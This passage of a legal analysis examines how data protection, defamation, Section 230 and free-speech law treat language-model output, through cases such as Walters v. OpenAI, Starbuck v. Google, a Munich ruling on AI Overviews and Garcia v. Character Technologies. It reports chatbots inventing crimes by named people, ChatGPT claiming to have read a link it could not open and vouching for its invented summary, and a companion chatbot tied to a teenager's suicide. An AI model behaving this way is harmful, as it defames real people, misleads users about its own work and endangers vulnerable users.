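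The law firm Simmons & Simmons objects in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that companies deploying a model would need considerable effort to examine its training. This is a real difficulty for a small company that has licensed a model from a large developer. The Board reduces the difficulty by letting the depth of the check vary with the risk.

### California's AB 1008

California took fewer steps to reach a test based on output. Its Consumer Privacy Act lets people find out what personal information a business holds about them and have it deleted. In 2024, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 1008 proposed to clarify that such information can exist in many formats. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, traces how the wording changed.

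The bill originally listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats, along with compressed and encrypted files. A coalition of industry associations objected that weights are "mathematical values assigned to connections within an AI model" and contain no personal data. Bauer-Kahan replied that models can recite their training data and that a language model is effectively a form of compression, like a .zip file. A business could use one to compress personal information and send it to a buyer.

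Her example proves less than she wanted, because the seller sends a compressed file that has to contain whatever the model does not. A birthday is in the weights only if the model has memorised it, in which case sending it takes almost no bits. If the model has no information about the birthday, sending it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

Bauer-Kahan settled the dispute by replacing the bill's reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", and the law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California legislative session roundup*. In a letter asking the governor for a veto, the trade group CCIA (2024) still called the new wording "inaccurate and misleading" and complained that the bill did not define AI systems.

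The new wording no longer depends on a theory of how models store data, but it is vague about how readily a system must output the information for the law to apply. It also covers more than memorisation, since a chatbot with a search function can output a person's address that its weights never contained. But the law is narrower than the GDPR in that it exempts publicly available information, and Bauer-Kahan dropped a clause that would have denied this exemption to data scraped from websites.

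### What a developer has to prove

| | Hamburg | EDPB | AB 1008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides | How language models store what they learn | How likely anyone is to obtain a person's data | Whether the system can output personal information |
| What the developer has to show | That the product is a language model | An insignificant likelihood for every person in the training data | The definition sets no standard of proof |
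| What a successful extraction would prove | Probably nothing about storage | That the model is not anonymous, if the means were reasonably likely | That the system is capable of such output |

Hamburg's rule gives companies certainty with almost no effort, because one finding about the technology covers every model. The rule therefore applies equally to a model that can reproduce a patient's medical file and one whose developer removed every name before training.

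The Board's rule requires a developer to prove a negative. Authorities look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, how it trained the model and which attacks it tested. One such attack, membership inference, tries to establish whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If the tested attacks fail, that is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. Suppose a training collection mentions ten million people, and an attack fails on 3,000 of them chosen at random. The developer can be 95% confident that the attack works on fewer than one person in 1,000, but it could still work on nearly 10,000 people. The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", and new attacks may succeed on a model that resists current ones.

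Some facts about the mechanism do help. The Board singles out differential privacy, a method in which the developer adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's data. In its simplest form, the method guarantees for every possible result that

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and that the same holds with the two sides exchanged. At ε = 0.1, including someone's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000 and the guarantee is worth little. A developer with a small ε has a proof about what its model can reveal, whereas "it stores only relations between tokens" is true of every language model, including those that recite their training texts.

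The developer has to show that its measures were effective. If an authority reads the developer's documents and still doubts this, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle on that ground alone. A developer therefore cannot protect itself by not testing, whereas under Hamburg's rule it would have no need to test to show that its model is anonymous.

### False statements about named people

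The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, based its GDPR complaints on what the model outputs. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a wrong birthday that ChatGPT gave for Schrems, as the IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024) reported. OpenAI neither corrected the date nor answered a request for the data it was processing, according to *Generative AI and data protection*. OpenAI said that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research", as quoted in Nexa's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*.

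The second complaint, which was far more serious, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. In the complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) quoted OpenAI's warning to users that, because of "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", output may not accurately reflect real people. It considered this warning an admission that OpenAI's model cannot comply with the law.

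The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and obliges companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. OpenAI's explanation is sound, but it does not address this duty, which applies to the statement however a company produces it. A credit agency that estimated people's debts at random could not defend a wrong figure by explaining its method.

OpenAI's best answer is that the GDPR measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing, and that a tool for generating plausible text, with a warning attached, serves its purpose even when it is wrong. This works for a short story but not for the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", because people who ask that want accurate information. OpenAI also defended ChatGPT on grounds of accuracy, pointing out in a reply quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory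 AI hallucinations* that it had since gained a search function that made it more accurate. noyb agreed that the false story no longer appeared and attributed this to the search function.

Such false answers are hard to remedy. noyb's *AI hallucinations* warned that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so the story might have entered the model afterwards, and only complete retraining could remove it for certain. Retraining would probably have done little to prevent the original answer, because the story is unlikely to have been in the training texts. The model had too little information about Holmen, and erasing what it had would have left it with less. A filter on his name might have worked, but it would also have suppressed true answers about him and about anyone who shares his name.

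Whether the weights contain personal data has little effect on a case like Holmen's, because even Hamburg's data protection authority treats a chatbot's answer about a named person as personal data and lets that person demand a correction.

### The Italian case

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further against OpenAI than any other authority, fining it €15 million in a decision of 2 November 2024 and ordering a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists the alleged violations, including training without a legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy, missing age checks and failure to report a data breach. None of them depended on what the weights contain, because training on personal data counts as processing it even if the model retains none of it.

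The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. It did not consider those allegations because it held that the case belonged in Ireland, where they remain open. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante's decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted one fine in Europe up to that point and none still in force.

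### A changing definition

The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether a language model contains personal data, but it has refined the definition of personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025) it held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for a company that can identify the people, but not for a recipient that cannot. The European Law Institute's *Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* recommends writing this judgment into the GDPR. The judgment could help a developer that buys coded training data. It is less useful for a model that outputs names, because a reader may know whose they are.

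In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, including one that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position of 21 October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their position keeps the existing definition, on which the EDPB based its test.

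The Commission's draft also contradicts the Hamburg thesis, since a recital quoted in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* acknowledges that personal data may "in some instances be retained in the AI system or the AI model". The member states' text would let developers rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems, subject to safeguards and people's right to object. A special rule in that text covers sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a training dataset by accident. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

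The fallback allows sensitive data to stay in the weights but regulates the model's outputs. It suits a company that runs its model behind filters better than one that publishes its weights, because publishing them gives third parties everything they contain. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* criticised the Commission's version of the rule for offering little guidance on how to erase data from a trained model. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can begin only after that.

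## Defamation: whether output is a statement of fact, and whose

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, complained under data protection law, but defamation is the older remedy for false accusations. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant published a damaging falsehood about them, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person. The falsehood must be a statement of fact, meaning that readers would take it to describe something real and that evidence could prove it true or false. "She stole from her clients" is a statement of fact, while "she is a dreadful accountant" is normally an opinion.

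In the United States the claimant must also prove fault. Private individuals have to show at least negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Public figures have to show "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In Germany a claimant who only wants the statement stopped does not have to prove fault.

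A company that says its software "only predicts words" could use that description to contest each of these elements. It could argue that a prediction asserts nothing, that the user, not the company, publishes the text, or that no employee knew what the software would produce. It could also argue that the words belong to the people who wrote the training texts.

### Search suggestions

Courts dealt with some of these arguments nearly a decade before ChatGPT, in disputes about search autocomplete. Google bases its suggestions partly on other people's searches. In a German case, typing a businessman's name brought up "Scientology" and "Betrug" ("fraud"). An appeal court in Cologne had rejected his claim because it thought the suggestions conveyed only that other users had searched for these combinations, or that the words appeared together on other people's pages.

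The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that decision in May 2013. It held that users would take the suggestions to mean that the man had a real connection with fraud and with Scientology. According to the Regional Court Munich I, which summarised the ruling in a later case about AI-generated answers (LG München I, 2026), Google could not present itself as a passive intermediary because its own program processed users' queries and formed the combinations. Google was therefore responsible for them in principle, but it normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

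France's Court of Cassation reached the opposite result a month later, in a case where Google suggested "escroc" ("crook") to people who typed an insurance company's name. It reasoned that the suggestions came from an automatic process, so Google did not intend to make the statement or give the words any meaning beyond their appearance side by side. In 2014 a Hong Kong court refused to dismiss a businessman's claim over suggestions that linked him to triads, because Google had designed the algorithm and was arguably a publisher.

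The German and French judges understood the technology in much the same way, but they disagreed because the German court asked what a reader would understand and the French court asked what Google had meant. Defamation usually depends on what a reader would understand, so how the text was produced is largely irrelevant to its meaning. Google also had a better argument then than a chatbot's developer has now, because a fragment such as "Name, fraud" can be read as a true report that people search for those words together, while a full sentence such as "He embezzled the foundation's money" can't be read that way.

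### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and received an accurate summary.

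In a second conversation, Riehl supplied only a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the chat log and his testimony to reconstruct what followed. ChatGPT answered that it had no access to the internet. Riehl entered the link again and received a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he entered it a third time, the answer named the defendant as Mark Walters. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real complaint did not concern him.

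The same kind of model produced both the accurate summary and the invented one by predicting tokens. The input for the accurate summary included the text of the complaint, while the input for the invented one contained little more than a web address. The model that produced the invented summary, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could not open the address and had little information about anything after 2021. When Riehl and Walters entered the same words the next day, ChatGPT described a different lawsuit with different parties.

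#### From "probabilistic" to the warnings

OpenAI began with a broad defence, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) that AI-generated content is by nature "probabilistic and not always factual", and questioning whether software "makes" statements at all. It also denied publication, arguing that ChatGPT helps users draft text that they own and must verify. Knowing Machines' *Walters v OpenAI* reads the first argument as suggesting that probabilistic output can never be a factual assertion. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County let the case continue in January 2024, but its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons, so it is not authority against the argument.

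By the time it sought summary judgment, OpenAI relied mainly on its warnings and on what Riehl knew. Its terms of use warned of "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", language that noyb later treated as an admission in Holmen's case. A shorter warning about inaccurate information was directly below the box where Riehl typed. OpenAI now told the court that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that software makes no statements. Its expert described ChatGPT as generating text "by predicting what words will come next", but mainly to explain why a developer cannot prevent every error, which is a point about fault.

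#### Three grounds

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, on three grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts", according to the extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Riehl had received repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) adds that she relied on ChatGPT's answers that it could not access the link and had no knowledge of the period when the foundation sued. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that Cason considered the first ground sufficient by itself.

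The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would invent things. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently and had not rebutted the expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. She also held that he was a public figure, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

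Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He had admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages.

#### How far the ruling reaches

The first ground matters most for other cases, but it depended heavily on an unusual reader. Riehl had the real complaint in front of him and had known Walters for more than a decade. He established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant typically has no document to check the answer against and no friend to ask about it.

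General warnings would help such an employer only a little. Suppose that 95% of a chatbot's statements about people are true and that its users know this. If the chatbot states that an applicant has a conviction for theft, an employer with no other evidence has good reason to think this is probably true. The warning is a reason to check, but it does not identify which statements are false. Readers similarly take news reports as statements of fact even though they know that newspapers make mistakes.

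*Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024) made a similar point to the court before the ruling, arguing that a disclaimer is only one part of the context, together with the company's marketing of ChatGPT as reliable and the chatbot's tendency to contradict its own statements about its limits. In Riehl's conversation, for example, ChatGPT first said it could not open the link, then claimed to have read the document. When he challenged the summary, it replied that the complaint against Walters appeared to be genuine.

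Eric Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough, there is little left to litigate in such cases. It also suggests that a leading company effectively sets the industry standard by which a court judges its care. AEI defends the result on the ground that it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what they read. Inforrm, a media law blog, notes that the court created no general test of a "reasonable AI user", and that as people come to trust these systems, it will become harder to assume that users disbelieve the output. On the same facts, an English claimant would probably fail for a simpler reason. English law requires serious harm to reputation, and a story told to one friend who did not believe it is unlikely to have caused any.

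### Starbuck v. Google

Several American claims have ended without a ruling on such questions. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a court sent a claim against Microsoft to arbitration, and the activist Robert Starbuck settled an earlier lawsuit about a chatbot within four months. Starbuck then sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI products generated between August and October 2025. The alleged statements include claims that he had sexually assaulted a minor, taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

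On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google assumed for its motion that AI output "can be defamatory", so the ruling does not decide whether a language model can assert a fact. Google argued instead that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept a claimant's factual allegations, draw reasonable inferences in their favour, and let the claim proceed if success is reasonably conceivable. The state's courts have compared this standard to possibility, whereas federal courts require plausibility.

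This low threshold explains why Adams could rely on the chatbot's statement about itself. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this answer although most of his complaint accused the same AI of inventing things. Adams replied that Google was in effect asking her to infer that the AI never told the truth. The court knew little about the system, so she considered it at least possible that it tracked its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated into the answer. She used the figure to infer that people other than Starbuck had received the statements in his complaint. His allegation that two people had approached him after Google's AI gave them false information about him also supported publication.

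Starbuck also alleged that the AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams would not rule out that a tool whose exact capabilities are "not yet universally understood" could examine its own design and report on it accurately. She called the theory sensational, but let it support the allegation of actual malice until the parties had exchanged evidence.

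Neither admission is good evidence by itself. Using a model does not change its weights, so the weights cannot contain a running count of the people it has misinformed. The system could report a real count only if Google had connected it to usage logs or put the figure into its input. A model can produce a seven-digit figure without having counted anything, just as it can produce a wrong birthday. The admission of bias is also unreliable, because a question that presupposes a hidden agenda makes the model more likely to confirm one.

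Technical knowledge would help a court here, provided it covers the whole product. Google's records would show whether its system had access to logs, and could also show how many users received the statements. The description "it only predicts the next word" does not show whether the system had that access.

Google cited *Walters* in its argument about the effect of its own disclaimers. Adams distinguished that Georgia case mainly because Cason had decided it after the parties had gathered evidence about who saw which warning. Starbuck's complaint mentioned no disclaimer, and Adams declined to assume what Google's warnings said or who had seen them. Delaware law also does not require that a reader believed the statement, so a claim there would not automatically fail because the reader was sceptical, as Riehl was.

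Starbuck had also complained to Google before the statements appeared, whereas Walters had not complained to OpenAI. He had posted about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Adams did not know what the letters said, but she considered it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and that the responsible people at Google did nothing. If Starbuck proves this, Google could hardly defend itself by saying its model is unpredictable, because it would have known what the model kept producing.

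### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Two months before the Delaware decision, a German court did decide whose statement an AI-generated answer is. Google's AI Overviews are short texts, generated by a language model, that appear above the usual search results with links to web pages. Two Munich publishing companies complained about the overviews that appeared when someone searched for the name of their online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested.

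One overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and included recommendations for customers. The overviews also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source they cited, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers.

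On 28 May 2026, LG München I, the court that had decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims. Google had argued that its search engine only displays other people's information automatically. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, mainly because they evaluated the search results in their own words and under their own headings, and because they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It held Google responsible for the results because the company had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone controlled its algorithms.

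Google also cited the 2013 autocomplete ruling and a 2018 ruling that largely protects search engines until they learn of an obvious violation. The Munich court found neither comparable. It reasoned that an autocomplete suggestion helps a user form a question, while an overview answers it. The court also said that people need search engines to find anything on the internet but can manage without overviews. Finally, it held that although Google cannot check whether every web page is truthful, it can compare an overview with the pages the overview relies on.

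The court was also concerned that if the overview did not count as Google's own statement, the publishers would often have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the accusations.

#### Why user checking was no defence

Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. An overview can likewise be understood without the linked pages, and the overviews in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if people generally treated overviews as untrustworthy and checked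 every link.

Judge Cason gave far more weight than the Munich court to the prospect that a reader would check the output. The facts explain part of the difference, since Riehl saw warnings on his screen and the overviews in the Munich case contained none. The legal standards also differed. The Munich court asked what an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand, while Cason asked what a reader in Riehl's position would understand.

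The two companies' outputs varied from one search or conversation to the next, and this too affected the two cases differently. OpenAI stressed that nobody had managed to reproduce the false claim about Walters. Google pointed out that the disputed overviews no longer appeared and that a newer one included a warning against confusing the publishers with another company. The Munich court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again.

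#### Free expression

The court treated some of the claims as opinions, including that the publishers were known for dubious practices. German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact, and the court accepted that Google, a foreign company, can in principle rely on freedom of expression. But it gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the overview, which did not express any person's conviction. It also considered offering AI-assisted search to be primarily a business activity. Since the opinions also rested on false factual claims, such as the connection with the other companies, the court held that the publishers' interest in their reputation outweighed Google's interest.

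Google was therefore held responsible for the text as its own statement, but received less protection for it because a machine had written it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because whether a text accuses someone depends on how readers understand it, while opinions are protected partly because people hold them. The result is still awkward in German doctrine, which defines an opinion by the speaker's personal relation to what they say, since the court had just denied that any person had that relation to the overview. In the United States, the question of protection arises separately, in arguments about whether the Constitution protects chatbot output.

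The judgment comes from a court of first instance in interim proceedings, where the parties only have to show that their facts are credible. The publishers also lost on two points, because they had not shown that the alleged cooperation with a debt collector was false and because one of the claims they challenged did not appear in the overviews.

### Section 230 and other people's words

American companies have a possible defence that Google did not raise in its Delaware motion. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, an online service cannot "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the person libelled can sue the user but generally not Facebook, even after complaining to the company. The immunity does not cover content that the service helped to create, because the statute defines a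 content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for the creation or development of the information.

In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch said during the hearing that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, and that such content goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" what others have written and is not protected. The quoted words echo Section 230's description of the software it covers. Gorsuch then asked the lawyer to assume this was right so that he could ask about recommendations. The Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

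A developer could reply that a model merely recombines other people's words. The best precedent for this is probably *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a Google search result placed the words "indecency with a child" directly before a man's name. Google's software had automatically joined text from two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases. Each entry was accurate, but the combined excerpt gave a damaging impression. A federal appeals court still held that Section 230 protected Google.

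In *O'Kroley*, Google only shortened and displayed a passage that somebody else had put online. A language model generates each word anew, so "recombination" can mean anything from quoting a sentence to writing a new one. Nearly all authors recombine existing words too. Section 230 refers to information rather than individual words, so the useful question is whether somebody else provided the damaging claim.

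| What the chatbot outputs | Source of the damaging claim | Case for immunity |
|---|---|---|
| An exact quotation from a page it has fetched | The author of the page | Strong |
| An accurate paraphrase of that page | The author, although the wording is new | Arguable |
| A false claim that mixes up two companies | No single source makes it | Weak, although *O'Kroley* gives some support |
| An accusation that no source contains | Nobody outside the system | Very weak |

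As far as anyone has shown, the false claim about Walters belongs in the last row. The overviews in Munich belong mostly in the third row. A false accusation that a model reproduces from its training data is harder to classify, because somebody else originally provided it, but users may see no link to a source and no sign that they are reading a quotation.

Developers would also struggle to reconcile the recombination argument with what they claim elsewhere. In copyright cases, they argue that their models learn general patterns and write something new. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* listed "generating never-before-seen content in seconds" as a core benefit of language models. A company that advertises new content has a weak claim that all of it comes from other people. The brief that relied on the expert cited no federal immunity, though OpenAI may have had tactical reasons for leaving out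 Section 230.

### Can a prediction state a fact?

If "it only predicts words" meant that no output states a fact, this would hold for true output as well as false. ChatGPT's accurate summary of the foundation's complaint would then contain no statement of fact about the complaint. But OpenAI's expert told the court that a model can summarise a report's main findings if it receives the text. A summary that conveyed no facts about the report would be useless, so the Munich court's remark about usefulness applies to the description of the mechanism as well as to warnings.

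The developer's best answer is that a product can be useful without asserting anything. A user who wants a short story, a slogan or a draft letter does not need factual claims, and even unreliable information can be useful as a lead. A journalist might value a tool whose tips are right one time in ten if each tip takes five minutes to check. This explains much of the product's value, but an accusation offered only as a lead can still do harm. Someone who repeats an unverified rumour that a treasurer stole money can generally be liable for it, even if they say they have not checked it.

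The user sees no sign of probability in the answer. A weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain includes a measure of uncertainty, but the answer about Walters was an ordinary declarative sentence. The probabilities used to generate it were for the next token, not for the truth of the accusation. A developer could change what readers understand by having the system state that it had found no source for a name, without having to change how the model predicts tokens.

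The mechanism matters more to fault. No employee at OpenAI formed a belief about Walters before the software produced his name, which is an obstacle for a public figure who must prove what people at the company knew. That defense is weaker once someone has reported a specific, recurring falsehood, as Starbuck says he did. For negligence, the question is which precautions were reasonable for a system known to invent facts. Musser and colleagues proposed that courts borrow from product liability law to judge how the company designed the system, and from the law on employers and agents to judge how it supervised the system after release.

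In the United States, a private person falsely accused by a chatbot can lose a defamation case even if every reader believed the accusation, as long as the developer took reasonable care. In Germany, the same person could obtain a court order against repetition without proving fault.

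## Speech and product liability: what a chatbot's words are in law

In copyright and defamation cases, it is mostly the companies that describe their models as statistics. Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have used the same description against the companies. Their lawyers argue that if a chatbot only strings likely words together, it expresses nothing, so the constitution does not protect its output as speech.

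### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with characters whose lines come from a language model. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He grew withdrawn, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built an earlier chatbot.

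The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech, including the power of courts to award damages for it. They relied on the right of the app's users to receive speech. In its motion, which Courthouse News quotes, the company argued that "the medium makes no difference" and cited earlier lawsuits over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons.

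On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because games communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music. Conway asked how a chatbot resembles a game, and found that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", but could have returned to the question once there was evidence.

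The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, described a broader victory than the ruling gave her. It wrote in its summary that the outputs were "nothing more than words strung together by probabilistic determinations" and lacked the human intention that expression requires. Conway left open whether the outputs were speech, and her discussion of speech does not mention probabilities.

### Does speech need a speaker?

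Garcia's own filing, as the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes it, called the chatbots "machines without sentience or cognition" and demanded that the company show an intention behind the words. The argument has four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects words only if somebody meant to express something by them.
2. A language model picks words by their probability and means nothing by them.
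3. Nobody at the company chose the words of a particular reply.
4. The reply is therefore not protected speech.

The intent requirement comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, where a court must decide whether an act is enough like speech to deserve protection. Conway agreed with the defendants that this test applies to acts, but she inferred from it that words must be expressive too. She wrote that speech communicates ideas and has a message, even if an unclear one. Most chatbot output would meet that standard.

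Conway then turned to a different test, from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. In that case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had imagined a platform that lets a language model decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them, and asked whether a human being had then made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked similar, but she did not explain why this test should govern the case. Barrett was asking whether the platform itself speaks when it removes posts, whereas Character Technologies was relying on the rights of the people who read the output.

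#### The rights of listeners

Goldman (2025), a law professor, rejects Conway's doubt outright in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Goldman thinks that words strung together are speech by definition and that a court can only question who is speaking. Figueroa (2026), in *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, draws a similar distinction from the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, who think the threshold question in American law is whether there is speech, not whether there is a speaker.

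The best precedent for this view is probably *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign authors had any. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a candidate's tax plan has much the same interest in the answer. *Lamont* shows that a reader's right can exist without a corresponding right of the sender, but because it involved human authors, it does not show that text without an author qualifies.

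If the first step of the argument were true in general, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and no company or reader could object on free speech grounds. The free speech group FIRE raised this sort of danger in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which warned against placing AI output entirely outside the First Amendment and complained that Conway had presumed the output to be non-expressive. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she erred. The consequence for political speech is a strong reason to reject the first step, whatever one thinks of Character.AI.

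The listener's right to receive speech fits Garcia's case less well. Goldman supports free speech defences but dislikes celebrating that right when the listener was allegedly addicted to the words and used them for self-harm.

#### The developer's choices

The third step leaves out post-training. A developer decides which example answers to train on, what raters should reward and which instructions the model receives. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a lawsuit over another teenager's death, chief executive Sam Altman said in an interview that OpenAI writes it so that people can see what behaviour the company intends. A company that trains its chatbot to present both sides of a dispute over abortion has made an editorial decision that the model's answers put into effect.

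Courts have protected calculated output before. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal trial court in Oklahoma treated PageRank, Google's numerical score for the importance of a web page, as a protected opinion. An algorithm calculated each score, but Google had chosen the criteria.

Post-training falls between the two cases that Barrett contrasted. In the first, a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, and the algorithm carries out the platform's choice. In the second, the platform leaves the judgment to a language model. In post-training, developers choose general policies, and the model applies them to conversations that nobody foresaw. The company therefore has a good claim that the policy is its own expression, but a weaker claim that each sentence the model produces is too.

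Companies also have a reason not to press this point. Claiming the words as their own makes it easier to hold them responsible for those words and harder for them to claim immunity under Section 230 as hosts of other people's information. Goldman observes that by arguing from listeners' rights, the defendants avoided saying who publishes the output, which preserved their defences against other claims such as defamation. In the Munich case on AI Overviews, the court held Google responsible for the words but did not give it full protection.

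Neither reply depends on whether a language model understands or intends anything. A court could accept the second step, treat the model only as an instrument, and still find protected speech because of the model's readers or makers. Conway noted in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, though nobody in the case had claimed it was. Some state bills on AI personhood make the same point.

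A finding that the output is speech would not end such a case either, because people pay damages for defamation and fraud, which are also speech. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character Technologies could cite many precedents in which courts dismissed claims that songs, games or films had led to a death. Those works were the same for every buyer, whereas a chatbot composes each reply to what one user has just written. The precedents fit a chatbot only if this difference is unimportant.

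### Products and design defects

Product liability is the law on injuries from defective goods. Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every unit has it. A separate claim, failure to warn, covers dangers that the manufacturer should have told users about.

Both claims require a product, and courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the information in a book is not a product, although the paper and binding are.

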